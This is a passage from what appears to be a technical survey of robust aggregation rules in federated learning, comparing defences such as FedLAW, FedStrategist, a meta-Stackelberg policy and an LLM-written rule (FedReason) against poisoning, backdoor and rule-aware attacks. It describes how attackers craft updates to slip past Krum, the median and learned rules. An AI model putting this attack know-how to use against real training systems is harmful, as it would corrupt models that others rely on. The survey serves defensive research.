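With 80 attackers, the theorem can guarantee the right direction only if honest gradients typically differ from their mean by less than about 3% of the mean's length. Its bound also increases with the number of attackers even if their share stays the same, whereas the trimmed mean's bound depends only on the share. The theorem therefore gives little support to the good experimental results of FedLAW (2026) on heterogeneous data. Since the bounds are upper limits on the error, they do not show that FedLAW is less accurate in practice.

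A further theorem shows that training settles near a good solution if $\beta$ shrinks at a suitable rate. The distance to that solution depends on the remaining bias and noise in the combined gradient.

### Losses that clients report themselves

The main theorem assumes that attackers falsify their gradients but that every reported loss is genuine. But the server can't check a loss that a client calculates on private data. FedLAW (2023) and FedAOT avoid this problem because the server measures the loss itself.

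A false loss can be very effective because the learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies the gradient term of the score but not the loss. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the value used in the experiments, a client that lowers its reported loss by 0.1 makes up for a shortfall of 10 in the agreement between gradients.

The supplement proves a second version of the theorem for attackers who falsify both. It assumes only that reported losses are not negative, so the most an attacker can do is report zero. The quantity under the square root in the error bound then gains the term

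$$\frac{2f}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{f}{n-f}\cdot m,$$

where $m$ is the honest clients' average loss. With 200 clients, 20 attackers, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $m = 0.5$, this term alone permits an error of about 15, measured in the same units as the gradient. With 80 attackers it permits an error of about 73. The bound says something about the direction of training only if the honest gradient is longer than that. The extra term shrinks as training reduces the honest loss, so false reports do the most damage to the guarantee early on, when the server is deciding which clients to exclude.

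Parsa and colleagues propose two further protections. The server can discard reported losses that are abnormally low compared with the rest, which would catch clients that under-report by a large amount. The gradient term is meant to handle clients that under-report only slightly. Such a client may gain weight at first, but Parsa and colleagues argue that its greater influence makes the conflict between its gradient and the honest ones more visible in later rounds. In their test of this attack, the attackers' weights still fell to almost zero, but under-reporting delayed the fall.

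However, the argument has a gap. It uses the main theorem to show that the combined gradient still points roughly in the honest direction, but that theorem assumes genuine losses. The version for false losses guarantees this only when its much larger error bound is less than the length of the honest gradient.

### Results with 200 clients

In their main experiments, Parsa and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with 10% to 40% of the 200 clients malicious. They simulated label flipping, inverse gradients (reversed updates), a backdoor, the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, and a "double" attack. In the double attack, half of the attackers reverse their gradients from the second round and the other half send randomly altered parameters from the fifth.

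The attackers were concentrated in particular class groups to make the test harder. With 40% malicious clients, attackers fill four of the ten groups. At $q = 0.9$, the honest clients hold only about 7% of the training images of each of those four classes. Even a rule that excluded only the attackers, and all of them, would leave the model little data on those classes.

The next table gives accuracy on MNIST at $q = 0.9$ with 40% malicious clients.

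| | Label flipping | Inverse gradient | Backdoor | Double | *A Little Is Enough* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedLAW (2026) | 87.5 | 87.4 | 87.9 | 87.5 | 70.1 |
| Bulyan | 87.5 | 83.8 | 33.9 | 85.5 | 21.2 |
| Median | 72.8 | 52.1 | 67.9 | 76.7 | 56.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 71.2 | 52.4 | 74.5 | 76.1 | 56.7 |
| Krum | 75.6 | 61.9 | 16.9 | 62.4 | 11.6 |
| FedAvg | 56.1 | 10.0 | 79.7 | 68.3 | 84.2 |

FedLAW (2026) outperforms the median, the trimmed mean and Krum by a wide margin in every column. Bulyan matches it under label flipping and comes within about four points of it under inverse gradients and the double attack, even though 80 of the 200 clients are attackers, well above the number Bulyan's guarantee covers.

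The backdoor column measures ordinary accuracy, not attack success. The attackers added a black square to their images and labelled the images at random, so the trigger had no target label. The result shows that FedLAW (2026) resists this kind of data poisoning, but not that it would stop a backdoor designed to make the model predict a particular label.

On CIFAR-10, the advantage under label flipping increases with the number of attackers:

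| | $q=0.6$, 10% malicious | $q=0.6$, 40% malicious | $q=0.9$, 10% malicious | $q=0.9$, 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedLAW (2026) | 74.6 | 70.5 | 66.9 | 58.9 |
| Bulyan | 73.5 | 62.2 | 64.9 | 53.6 |
| Median | 73.5 | 52.4 | 63.9 | 44.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 73.1 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 43.5 |
| Krum | 27.7 | 25.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 |
| FedAvg | 72.2 | 51.2 | 61.7 | 41.2 |

The clearest result in favour of FedLAW (2026) is its lead of 8.3 points over Bulyan at $q = 0.6$. In the last column, the gap of 5.3 points between them is uncertain because Bulyan's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.4 points across runs. Under inverse gradients at $q = 0.9$ with 40% malicious clients, FedLAW reached 59.38%, compared with 56.24% for Bulyan, 38.17% for the trimmed mean and 17.03% for Krum.

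When attackers are few and the data is less heterogeneous, the choice of rule often makes no practical difference. Under label flipping on MNIST with $q = 0.6$ and 10% malicious clients, FedLAW (2026) scored 92.63%, the trimmed mean 92.15%, the median 92.09% and undefended FedAvg 92.65%. FedLAW also scored lower than other rules in some comparisons. Under the double attack with the same dataset and $q$ but 20% malicious clients, it scored 92.4%, while a rule based on the geometric median scored 94.3%.

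The server can reach high test accuracy without identifying every attacker. Under the double attack on CIFAR-10 with $q = 0.9$ and 80 attackers, it excluded about 90% of the attackers (72 clients) but also gave almost no weight to about 13 honest clients. Detection was better under label flipping, inverse gradients and the backdoor, where the server often excluded every attacker.

The server in these experiments also had more information than a real one would. It used the true share of attackers to set $s$, though the trimmed mean and Krum also used this information. Parsa and colleagues chose $\beta$ by measuring accuracy on a clean validation set, which a server without proxy data would lack, and they tuned Bulyan in the same way. Under label flipping at $q = 0.9$ with 40% malicious clients, average accuracy ranged from 82.5% to 87.7% on MNIST and from 53.9% to 59.7% on CIFAR-10, depending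 on $\beta$. A poor choice of $\beta$ could therefore eliminate the method's lead over Bulyan on CIFAR-10 and make it less accurate than Bulyan on MNIST.

FedLAW (2026) had its worst result in the MNIST table under the attack from *A Little Is Enough* (last column), scoring 70.1% against 84.2% for undefended FedAvg. Parsa and colleagues argue that attackers who stay close to the honest gradients can do little harm. FedAvg's score is consistent with that, but their own method scored lower. The false updates lie near the average of the genuine ones, so they may get better alignment scores than honest clients with unusual data. If the server kept all 80 attackers and only 40 honest clients, the attackers would hold about two-thirds of the weight, compared with 40% under equal weighting of all clients. Krum, which also prefers updates close to many others, fell to 11.6% under the same attack.

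## Learned policies that choose among hand-designed rules

Since no hand-designed rule works best in every situation, a server could keep the existing rules and learn only when to use each one. This policy has much less to learn than a network that weights every update, because it makes only a few decisions per round.

Three systems take this approach, each giving the learned policy more freedom than the last. *FedStrategist* (Haque, Kamal and Hossain, 2025) trains a small agent to pick one of three rules. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy that adjusts the settings of a fixed sequence of defences. *FedReason* has a large language model write the rule as a short program.

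| | FedStrategist | Meta-Stackelberg defence | FedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes | Variance of update lengths, average similarity of directions, length of the average update | Last two hidden layers of the global model | Statistics computed from the updates, accuracy on proxy data, notes from earlier calls |
| Chooses | FedAvg, median or Krum | Cap on update length, share of values to trim, strength of a final clean-up | Any short program that combines the updates |
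| Decides | Every round | Every round | Every ten rounds |
| Guided by | Gain in accuracy, minus a charge for computation | Loss on generated and reconstructed data | A prompt that names test accuracy as the goal |
| Server's data | A small validation set | 100 or 200 images, expanded by a generative model | 500 labelled images |

All three need proxy data, even when the rules they choose do not.

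### FedStrategist: one of three rules in each round

FedStrategist treats the choice of rule as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one option and sees the result of that option only. An earlier system, SARA, judged each rule by its past results alone. FedStrategist also takes the current round into account. It collects the three measurements in the table into a vector $x$, and picks the rule $a$ with the highest value of

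$$x^\top \theta_a + 1.5\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}.$$

The first term predicts the reward from past rounds, using fitted coefficients $\theta_a$. The second is a bonus for rules that the server has seldom tried under similar conditions, which the matrix $A_a$ records. After the round, the agent receives the reward

$$R = (\text{accuracy now} - \text{accuracy before}) - \lambda\, C_a,$$

where $C_a$ is a fixed charge of 0.1 for FedAvg, 0.4 for the median and 0.8 for Krum.

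Haque and colleagues tested the agent on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, five of them malicious. In the loud attack, a malicious client multiplies its honest update by a large factor, such as five. In the stealthy attack, it scales its false update to the average length of the honest ones. The table shows final accuracy in per cent; a larger Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ means the clients' data are more similar.

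| | α = 0.1, loud | α = 0.5, stealthy | α = 10, loud |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 20.17 | 39.43 | 43.29 |
| Median | 27.38 | 33.25 | 44.39 |
| Krum | 10.00 | 21.41 | 39.97 |
| FedStrategist | 28.73 | 38.82 | 44.31 |

With the most heterogeneous data, Krum does no better than random guessing. Li, Ngai and Voigt found that Krum did badly at this level of heterogeneity even without attackers, so the heterogeneity probably explains more of the failure than the attack does. Haque and colleagues also ran the loud attack at $\alpha = 0.5$ and report that the agent again did better than all three fixed rules.

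The agent's lead over the median at $\alpha = 0.1$ is only 1.35 points. The paper reports how much accuracy varied over the last ten rounds but not across repeated runs, so the lead could be due to chance. At $\alpha = 10$, the paper calls Krum the clear winner among the fixed rules and says the agent learned to follow it, but Krum has the lowest score in the paper's table.

The results for the stealthy attack are harder to interpret because undefended FedAvg scored highest. Haque and colleagues argue that FedAvg's model was nevertheless compromised, and that the agent learned a more cautious policy. But the agent chose FedAvg in 92% to 94% of rounds, so its policy was not more cautious. They also measured only ordinary accuracy, which can't reveal a hidden compromise. If the stealthy clients' updates kept their honest direction, as the loud clients' did, then shortening them made them nearly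 harmless, and FedAvg was the right choice.

According to the paper, a higher $\lambda$ makes the agent more cautious. By the formula, it should make the agent less cautious, because it raises the penalty for choosing the median or Krum more than the penalty for choosing FedAvg. In the test, $\lambda$ made almost no difference. The agent chose FedAvg in 92% of rounds at $\lambda = 0.1$ and in 94% at 0.5, 1 and 2.

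### The meta-Stackelberg defence: training against attackers that learn

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Here the server commits to a defence policy, and the attacker looks for the most damaging response. The server should therefore choose the policy that works best once the attacker has responded to it, which may not be the one that works best against today's attacks.

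The server doesn't know which kind of attacker it will face. It could settle for the policy with the best average result over a list of attack types, but that policy would stay the same once real attacks began to reveal the attacker's type. The "meta" part of the method instead looks for a good starting policy, one that performs well after a few steps of adjustment. Before federated training begins, the server repeats these steps in a simulation with ten clients:

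1. It samples several attack types from a list.
2. For each type, it adjusts the current policy by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error guided by rewards.
3. It lets the simulated attacker learn a response to the adjusted policy.
4. It improves the starting policy using the results against those responses.

The server then goes on adjusting the policy during the first part of real training, for 50 rounds on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

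The policy controls three numbers. The first caps the length of every update. The second sets how many values a trimmed mean discards, which lets the policy move gradually from the plain average to the median. The third controls a clean-up that is meant to remove backdoors from the finished model and has no effect on training. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version that used separate policies for backdoors and for attacks on overall accuracy. That version required upper limits on the share of malicious clients and on how much the clients' data differ.

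The simulation needs data that resembles the clients' data. The main text of the 2024 paper assumes that the server has a small random sample of it, while in the appendix the server reconstructs 200 images from the updates of the first 20 rounds. The server also reconstructs images during the online stage to estimate its rewards. Li and colleagues blur these images to protect privacy, but reconstructing clients' images at all defeats much of the purpose of federated learning.

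#### What the theorems cover

The convergence theorem shows that pre-training reaches a point where neither side can gain more than about $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy slightly. The number of iterations grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and the number of simulated runs per iteration as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about 64 times as many runs in total. The theorem does not bound the damage an attacker can do to the real model, and it does not rule out a much better policy further away.

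The theorem also assumes that every gain for the attacker is a proportional loss for the server. This holds for an attacker who wants to ruin the model, but it excludes backdoor attackers, who also want ordinary accuracy to stay high. Another assumption is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which makes the learning problem behave somewhat like one with a single peak. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this condition lacks a theoretical justification here. The theorem also covers a version of the algorithm that uses second derivatives, whereas the experiments use Reptile, an approximation that needs less computation.

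A separate result bounds how much the policy's reward against an attack absent from pre-training can differ from its average reward against the known attacks. The bound depends on the statistical distance between the sequences of events that the attacks produce. This distance reaches its maximum of 1 if two attacks never send the same vectors, even if the vectors are very similar. The bound is then as large as the total reward, so it gives no guarantee.

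#### Results on unseen attacks

Li and colleagues compared a policy pre-trained on fixed attacks with one pre-trained on attackers that learn. Against local model poisoning, a fixed attack that pushes the model away from the direction it would otherwise take, the policy pre-trained on learning attackers did only slightly worse than one whose pre-training also included that attack. The policy pre-trained on fixed attacks adapted slowly to a learning attacker on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10.

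On MNIST, accuracy after 250 rounds was 86.5% against the learning attacker used in pre-training, and 86.9% and 87.2% against two unseen ones. The 87.2% is weak evidence of generalisation, because that attacker was a restricted version of the one used in pre-training and could vary one number instead of three.

The policy trained on fixed attacks also worked against new combinations of them. Against local model poisoning together with a distributed backdoor, in which the attackers split the trigger among themselves, it reached 69.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 21.4% attack success. FLTrust had similar accuracy, 70.1%, but 76.2% attack success. Unfamiliar triggers were harder to defend against, and when the server had to invent triggers for its simulation, the real backdoor still worked on nearly half of the test images at the end of training.

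### FedReason: a language model that writes the rule

FedReason calls Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, every 10 rounds, starting at round 1. The model writes code that the server runs on the client updates. It reads up to 6,000 characters of printed results per run, such as the length of each update and its similarity to the others, but never receives the full updates. It can also test up to six candidate models on the proxy data. It then submits a program that the server applies until the next call. The prompt includes a warning that clients may be malicious and suggestions of techniques such as clipping. The model may not train anything on the server.

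The attack tests used CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them malicious, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The sign-flipping clients also tripled the length of their updates. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ProxySel is a control that uses the same proxy images to pick the best of three variants of plain averaging in each round.

| | No attack | Sign flipping | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedReason | 87.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
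| FLTrust | 87.8 | 86.0 | 86.2 |
| FedAvg | 87.3 | 10.0 | 78.9 |
| Median | 84.9 | 57.2 | 71.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.1 | 51.4 | 71.9 |
| Krum | 53.0 | 51.8 | 52.7 |
| ProxySel | 87.3 | 10.0 | 80.5 |

FLTrust was the best fixed rule in hindsight under both attacks, and it beat FedReason in all four paired runs, by 0.99 points on average. A server that already holds suitable proxy data would have done slightly better with FLTrust and no language model. However, the language model could not have written FLTrust, because FLTrust trains on the server. Among the fixed rules the language model could have written, the median was best under sign flipping and FedAvg was best under label flipping. FedReason beat the median by 28 points and FedAvg by 6, though neither of those rules uses proxy data.

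Under sign flipping, the language model excluded all three attackers in the first round. In the run that *FedReason* describes in detail, it identified three updates that were about three times the median length, resembled each other and pointed away from the rest. A standard check, which compares each client with the average of the others, had flagged all seven honest clients because the attackers' long updates dominated every average. The model avoided this problem by comparing clients in pairs. The proxy data hardly helped at this stage, because excluding the three clients raised accuracy only from 11.4% to 12.6%, which is within the noise.

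Label flipping took longer to detect. The server permanently excluded all three attackers from round 11 in one run and from round 21 in the other, where the program had readmitted them in round 20. The proxy data did help here. When the language model tested clients' models individually, the attackers' models scored between 5.6% and 13.4%, while the model from an honest client with unusual data scored 37.6%.

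Using the language model cost an average of $0.79 per 60-round training run. It also sent information about clients to an outside company, since the printed statistics often revealed which classes a client held.

### Can a policy do worse than its worst rule?

It may seem that a policy can be no worse than the worst rule it can choose. This is true within a single round, because the policy's output is the output of one of its rules. If every rule on the menu has a finite robustness coefficient $\kappa$, the policy satisfies the same inequality with the largest of them:

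$$\kappa_{\text{policy}} \le \max(\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_k).$$

A policy that chooses among rules keeps at least the weakest rule's guarantee, even if attackers control the choice. Adding a rule can therefore weaken the policy's guarantee. With 100 clients and ten attackers, a policy that can choose between the trimmed mean and Krum has only Krum's bound of 6.6, not the trimmed mean's tighter bound of 0.84.

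FedStrategist has no such guarantee because it can choose FedAvg, which has no finite $\kappa$. Even rare use of FedAvg is dangerous, because attackers could send enormous vectors in every round. The median and Krum would ignore these vectors, but FedAvg would include them in the average. The agent might learn to avoid FedAvg when update lengths vary widely, but only after trying it under those conditions.

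The meta-Stackelberg policy can also choose the plain average, by trimming nothing and setting the cap at the length of the longest update. Under inner product manipulation on CIFAR-10, a fixed trimmed mean reached 65.4% accuracy and FedAvg reached 13.7%. The policy could have chosen settings close to those of the trimmed mean, but with pre-training alone it reached only 12.8%. With online adaptation alone, it reached 37.6%. With both, the version pre-trained on fixed attacks reached 68.6%.

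Over several rounds, a policy can do worse than every rule it can choose from, because different attacks hurt different rules. In the earlier example of five honest clients and two attackers, the attackers might send −10 in one round and 0.9 in the next. The table shows how far each method would then move the parameter. The honest mean would move it by 2.08 in total.

| | Attackers at −10 | Attackers at 0.9 | Total |
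|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −2.11 | 1.00 | −1.11 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Policy that picks the weaker rule each time | −2.11 | 0.90 | −1.21 |

Each fixed rule is the better choice in one of the rounds, but a badly timed policy gets the worse result in both.

FedReason has no menu, so even the single-round argument doesn't apply. The server checks that the program's output is a valid model and that the change is at most ten times as long as the longest client update, but very bad rules can pass both checks. Two runs without attackers show this. In one, which also had no proxy feedback, the language model kept a harmful way of weighting clients and finished at 38.8%, while FedAvg reached 71.1%. In the other, it excluded two honest clients in 36 of 40 rounds. It classified them as label flippers because their updates made the model less likely to predict one class. Neither client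 had any images of that class, and honest training on such data has the same effect.

ProxySel stayed at 10% under sign flipping because all three rules it could choose from were forms of averaging, and none of them could exclude the attackers.

### Steering the choice

Attackers can influence a policy's choice because they supply part of what it observes. Consider FedStrategist's setting of 20 clients, five of them malicious. Suppose that every honest update has length 1 and that any two honest updates have a cosine similarity of 0.1. The attackers all send the same vector, also of length 1, at right angles to every honest update. The agent's three measurements barely change:

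| | 20 honest clients | 15 honest clients and 5 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of update lengths | 0 | 0 |
| Average cosine similarity | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Length of the average update | 0.38 | 0.39 |

An agent that has learned to use FedAvg in calm rounds will probably use it here too. The resulting update moves the model 0.30 in the honest clients' average direction and 0.25 in the attackers' direction. Switching to Krum would be worse, because Krum would return the attackers' vector. With $f = 5$, each client has 13 neighbours, and four of an attacker's neighbours are identical to it, so its score is only 18, compared with 23.4 for an honest client.

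FedStrategist's stealth test shows how easily this could happen. When five clients disguised the length of their updates, the agent used FedAvg in more than nine out of ten rounds. FedAvg was the most accurate rule in that test, so using it did no measurable harm, but a more damaging attack with the same disguise could exploit that choice. Haque and colleagues leave attackers who manipulate several measurements at once to future work.

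The reward should eventually correct a bad choice, but only if the attack lowers accuracy on the proxy data, which a backdoor may not do. Attackers can also make the reward misleading, because it measures the change in accuracy since the previous round. For example, an attack during a round with the median might lower accuracy from 40% to 30%. If the attackers then behave honestly during a round with FedAvg and accuracy returns to 40%, the agent records a loss of ten points for the median and a gain of ten for FedAvg. To do this on purpose, the attackers would have to predict which rule comes next. They could try to work out the pattern from the global models they receive.

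FedReason's language model inspects the updates only every tenth round, so attackers could behave well in those rounds and attack in between. The programs it wrote kept a running record of suspicious clients, which might catch some of these attackers. The experiments did not test this strategy, because the attackers were active from the first round and never changed tactics.

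## Attackers who know the aggregation rule

In most of the experiments described so far, the attackers behaved the same way whatever rule the server used. An attacker who knows the rule can run it on their own computer and adjust a false update until the rule accepts it. Attackers may know the rule because the service provider has published it to earn users' trust, as Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) note in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*.

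### Attacks on Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Fang, Cao and colleagues treat each round as an optimisation problem. The attacker estimates which way the global model would move without an attack, then looks for false updates that push it as far as possible in the opposite direction. Against Krum, this means finding the largest step in that direction that Krum would still select. On MNIST, the attack raised the error rate of a neural network trained with Krum from 11% to 75%. Label flipping, which doesn't depend on the rule, had limited success against the same defences.

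The result is consistent with the proofs for these rules. The early theorems describe how the error shrinks with more data but leave out constant factors, so an error 100 times as large can satisfy the same formula. Bounds on $\kappa$ include the constants, but Krum's bound is loose enough to permit serious damage when honest clients differ.

Fang, Cao and colleagues also tried measuring each update's effect on validation loss and removing harmful updates before aggregation. This worked against attacks built for the trimmed mean but not against those built for Krum. FedLAW (2023) and FedAOT also rely on the loss over the server's data, but they adjust each client's weight instead of removing its update, so these results may not carry over to them.

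*Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) describes a newer backdoor attack in which the attacker sees no honest updates and knows only that the server uses Krum or Multi-Krum. The attacker trains several clean models on its own data to estimate where the honest updates will lie, then moves its backdoored update towards the densest part of that group.

The attack was tested on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. Ten took part in each round, three of them malicious, which is the most that Krum's condition allows. The table gives attack success in the final round, in per cent. The scaled backdoor enlarges the false update, while constrain-and-scale also penalises updates that look unusual.

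| | Scaled backdoor | Constrain-and-scale | Selection-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 98.52 | 100 | 95.64 |
| Krum | 7.91 | 75.99 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 5.35 | 99.54 | 99.74 |

Krum and Multi-Krum stopped the crude attack but not the new, selection-aware one. However, the older constrain-and-scale attack already worked almost perfectly against Multi-Krum. It scored lower against Krum, partly because of the choice of round. Averaged over the rounds after each attack first succeeded, the success rate was 92.2% for constrain-and-scale and 98.6% for the selection-aware attack, a much smaller difference than the gap in the table.

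Krum selected a malicious update in 29 of the 100 rounds, up from 9 with the comparison attack. Random choice among the ten updates would select a malicious one in about 30 rounds, so the attack made Krum about as likely as random choice to select one. That was enough for the attack to succeed because the selected update becomes the whole change to the model. The backdoor also persisted after the rounds in which Krum selected a malicious update, and attack success was above 90% in 63 rounds.

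The model's ordinary accuracy under Krum was 91.8% despite the attack. Krum reached only 53% without any attack in FedReason's experiments, which also used CIFAR-10 with ten clients per round. Subramanian and colleagues started the attack from a model that had already trained on honest updates for some rounds, which may explain part of the difference. Their figures may not apply to servers where Krum works less well even without an attack. Subramanian and colleagues expect the attack to weaken when the attacker's data is unlike other clients' data, or when honest updates are very close together.

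The same attack reached 97.65% success against the trimmed mean, which it was not designed to attack. This is weak evidence about adaptation, because the trimmed mean also defends poorly against ordinary backdoors. Across seven data-poisoning attacks on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues measured average success rates of 69.2% with the trimmed mean, 76.7% with plain averaging and 29.1% with Krum. On the same dataset, Subramanian and colleagues reached 99.95% against Krum. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that Krum's resistance to backdoors depends heavily on attackers not adapting to it.

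### Attackers who don't know the rule

Keeping the rule secret may not help much. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) studies attackers who know neither the rule nor what any other client sends, and who don't communicate with each other. Each attacker computes an honest update and shifts it in the opposite direction. It uses the global model's movements in earlier rounds to decide how large the shift should be, so that the false update stays within the normal range.

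Mouri and colleagues compared this with the 2019 attack, in which attackers know the rule and share their updates. In both attacks, 20% of clients were malicious, and the data was split evenly among clients, which suits robust rules best. The table shows percentage accuracy without an attack and the percentage points lost under each attack, averaged over the last tenth of training.

| | MNIST: no attack | XFED | 2019 attack | CIFAR-10: no attack | XFED | 2019 attack |
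|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 94.6 | 12.2 | 14.3 | 82.4 | 26.1 | 34.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7 | 15.2 | 21.3 | 80.4 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6 | 12.5 | 11.9 | 81.6 | 21.9 | 12.6 |

The better-informed attackers gained at most 8.4 points over XFED, and they did worse than XFED against Multi-Krum. The table shows that attackers can cause much of the damage without the extra knowledge, but it doesn't measure how much that knowledge could help, because the 2019 attack doesn't make the best possible use of it. The paper's Fashion-MNIST results are less reliable, since several figures for the comparison attacks are identical to those in another block of results, which suggests a copying error.

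Attackers can also learn from the server's response. In *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025), the attacker tests each new global model to estimate whether the model now contains the backdoor. The attacker makes its next update look more like an honest one if the backdoor is missing, and attacks more aggressively if it is present. McGaughey and colleagues report an average increase of 47.07% in attack success across nine robust rules and two datasets.

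This method could also work against a learned rule. It needs only the global model, which the server has to send to its clients, and it doesn't require the rule to have a known formula.

### A limit on any weighted average

Many aggregation rules, learned or not, return a weighted average of the updates. For these rules, a simple calculation bounds the effect attackers can have in one round, however much they know.

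Let the weights $\lambda_i$ be non-negative and sum to one, and let $W$ be the attackers' total weight. Write $a$ for the weighted average of the attackers' updates and $h$ for the weighted average of the honest ones. The server's result is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\Delta_i = (1-W)\,h + W\,a = h + W\,(a-h),$$

so its distance from the weighted honest average is exactly

$$W\,\lVert a-h\rVert.$$

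Attackers can increase this distance by gaining weight or by sending updates far from the honest ones. If the server clips every update to a length of at most $R$, then $a$ and $h$ are also at most $R$ long, and the distance is at most $2RW$. If no client's weight exceeds $1/(n-f)$, the $f$ attackers together hold at most

$$W \le \frac{f}{n-f}.$$

With ten clients and two attackers, $W$ is at most 0.25 and the distance is at most $0.5R$. Attackers can reach this limit. Suppose six honest clients send the same update of length $R$ and the two attackers send its negative. If the rule gives each of these eight clients one-eighth of the weight, the attackers move the result by $0.5R$.

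The calculation so far compares the result with a weighted honest average, which could itself be far from the honest mean. The cap takes care of this too. An equal share among the honest clients is $1/(n-f)$, so none of them can have more than that. Their weights sum to $1-W$, which means that they fall short of equal shares by $W$ in total. The result therefore differs from the honest mean by attackers' updates with total weight $W$ and missing honest updates with total weight $W$. Each contributes at most $RW$, and the distance from the honest mean is again at most $2RW$. (If clipping shortens some honest updates, this means the mean of the clipped updates.)

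A wrong estimate of $f$ does less harm here than it does to the trimmed mean. Suppose the server expects two attackers and so caps each client's weight at one-eighth, but there are actually three attackers. Together they can hold at most three-eighths of the weight, so the limit rises from $0.5R$ to $0.75R$ instead of disappearing.

But this guarantee is weaker than that of plain averaging with clipped updates, which gives two attackers among ten a combined weight of exactly 0.2, for a limit of $0.4R$. The capped rule's limit is higher because the rule may exclude honest clients and keep the attackers. A cap prevents a learned rule from failing completely, but it doesn't show that the learning helps.

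The limit also depends on the length of the updates rather than on how much the honest ones differ. If all honest clients send the same vector, a rule with a finite $\kappa$ must return it exactly, but a capped average may still be wrong by $0.5R$. When honest clients differ, this error may be longer than the honest mean. Eight honest updates of length $R$ with a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.5 have a mean of length $0.75R$, so the result must still point roughly the right way. At a similarity of 0.1, their mean is only $0.46R$ long, and the limit no longer rules out a result that points the wrong way.

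Errors can also add up from round to round, and a backdoor may need only a small change to the model. In the CIFAR-10 experiment above, the selection-aware attack reached 95.64% success under FedAvg, where three attackers among ten would hold about 30% of the weight. Limiting the attackers' weight is therefore not enough to stop a backdoor.

### Which learned rules the limit covers

The next table shows the calculation for ten clients and two attackers, assuming the server clips every update to length $R$. Any two clipped updates are at most $2R$ apart, so a limit of $2R$ adds no guarantee beyond clipping.

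| | Highest possible weight for one client | Limit on distance from honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1/10 | $0.4R$ |
| Multi-Krum, $m=n-f$ | 1/8 | $0.5R$ |
| FedLAW (2026), $t=1/(n-f)$ | 1/8 | $0.5R$ |
| Krum | 1 | $2R$ |
| Attack-adaptive aggregation | 1 | $2R$ |
| FedAOT | 1 | $2R$ |

Krum's separate guarantee comes from the distances between updates, not from its weights. The learned rules in the last two rows have no such guarantee.

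FedLAW (2026) limits the attackers' total weight by capping each client's weight, whatever scores it gives the clients. The limit therefore holds even if attackers lie about their losses, although such lies greatly weaken the method's own theorem. However, the cap has to be tight. In the main experiments of Parsa and colleagues, the cap was 1/110 when 80 of the 200 clients were attackers. If the scores favoured the attackers, they could together hold 73% of the weight, compared with 40% under equal weighting. With 20 attackers, the cap was 1/170, which allows them at most 12%.

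A similarity score alone gives no comparable protection. In attack-adaptive aggregation, attackers can receive all the weight if their updates score modestly higher than the honest ones, and nothing in the method prevents false updates from doing so. The network may make this unlikely for attacks similar to those it was trained on, but that needs to be tested experimentally.

FedAOT and FedLAW (2023) have no cap either. FedLAW also shrinks the model, so its result is not a plain weighted average of updates.

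The server could cap each client's weight in any of these methods. It would clip the updates, compute the weights as usual, and then move the weights to the nearest set in which no client has more than $1/(n-f)$, much as FedLAW (2026) does. The rule could then exclude at most $f$ clients. FedAOT could no longer give almost all the weight to the two honest clients among 20, as it did in its most extreme test, unless the server set the cap very high.

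Clipping must also use a limit that attackers can't set. In FedReason and the meta-Stackelberg defence, the limit can depend on the longest client update, which an attacker can make as long as it likes.

### How researchers have tested learned rules

A learned aggregation rule can fail against an attack that was not in its training, or against one designed to exploit the trained rule itself. Tests against the second kind of attack are much rarer.

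| Method | Attacks in the main tests | Attack optimised against the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-adaptive aggregation | Simulated attacks and unseen backdoor patterns | No |
| DeepSet-TM | Six attacks on predictions | Yes, but only for predictions |
| FedAOT | Label flipping | No |
| FedLAW (2026) | Five fixed attacks, plus false loss reports | No, though the false reports target its scores |
| FedStrategist | Two fixed attacks | No |
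| Meta-Stackelberg defence | Fixed attacks and attackers that learn | Yes |
| FedReason | Sign flipping and label flipping | No |

Even without any optimisation, unseen backdoor patterns defeated the network in *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation* when there were enough attackers.

Dhasade and colleagues ran the strongest test of a trained network, using a PGD attacker that knows the server's rule, the honest clients' replies and the correct answer. DeepSet-TM mostly withstood this attack when replies were short and bounded, but that doesn't show that a network trained to weight client updates would also withstand it.

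A brief search found no independent study that optimises an attack against a trained aggregator of client updates. The closest is the work of Li and colleagues, who tested the meta-Stackelberg defence against attackers that learn, but they designed both the attacks and the defence. The search is weak evidence that no independent study exists, and it gives no reason to think such aggregators are safe.

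Testing every rule against the same attacks can make a comparison look fairer than it is. *FedGuard* (2025) trains a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to recognise malicious clients. Its experiments assign attackers methods from a fixed list and reuse those choices for every defence, with 10% to 90% of clients malicious, which removes luck from the comparison. But researchers have been designing attacks against Krum and the trimmed mean since at least 2019, and a list of well-known attacks is likely to include some of them, but none designed against a new learned rule.

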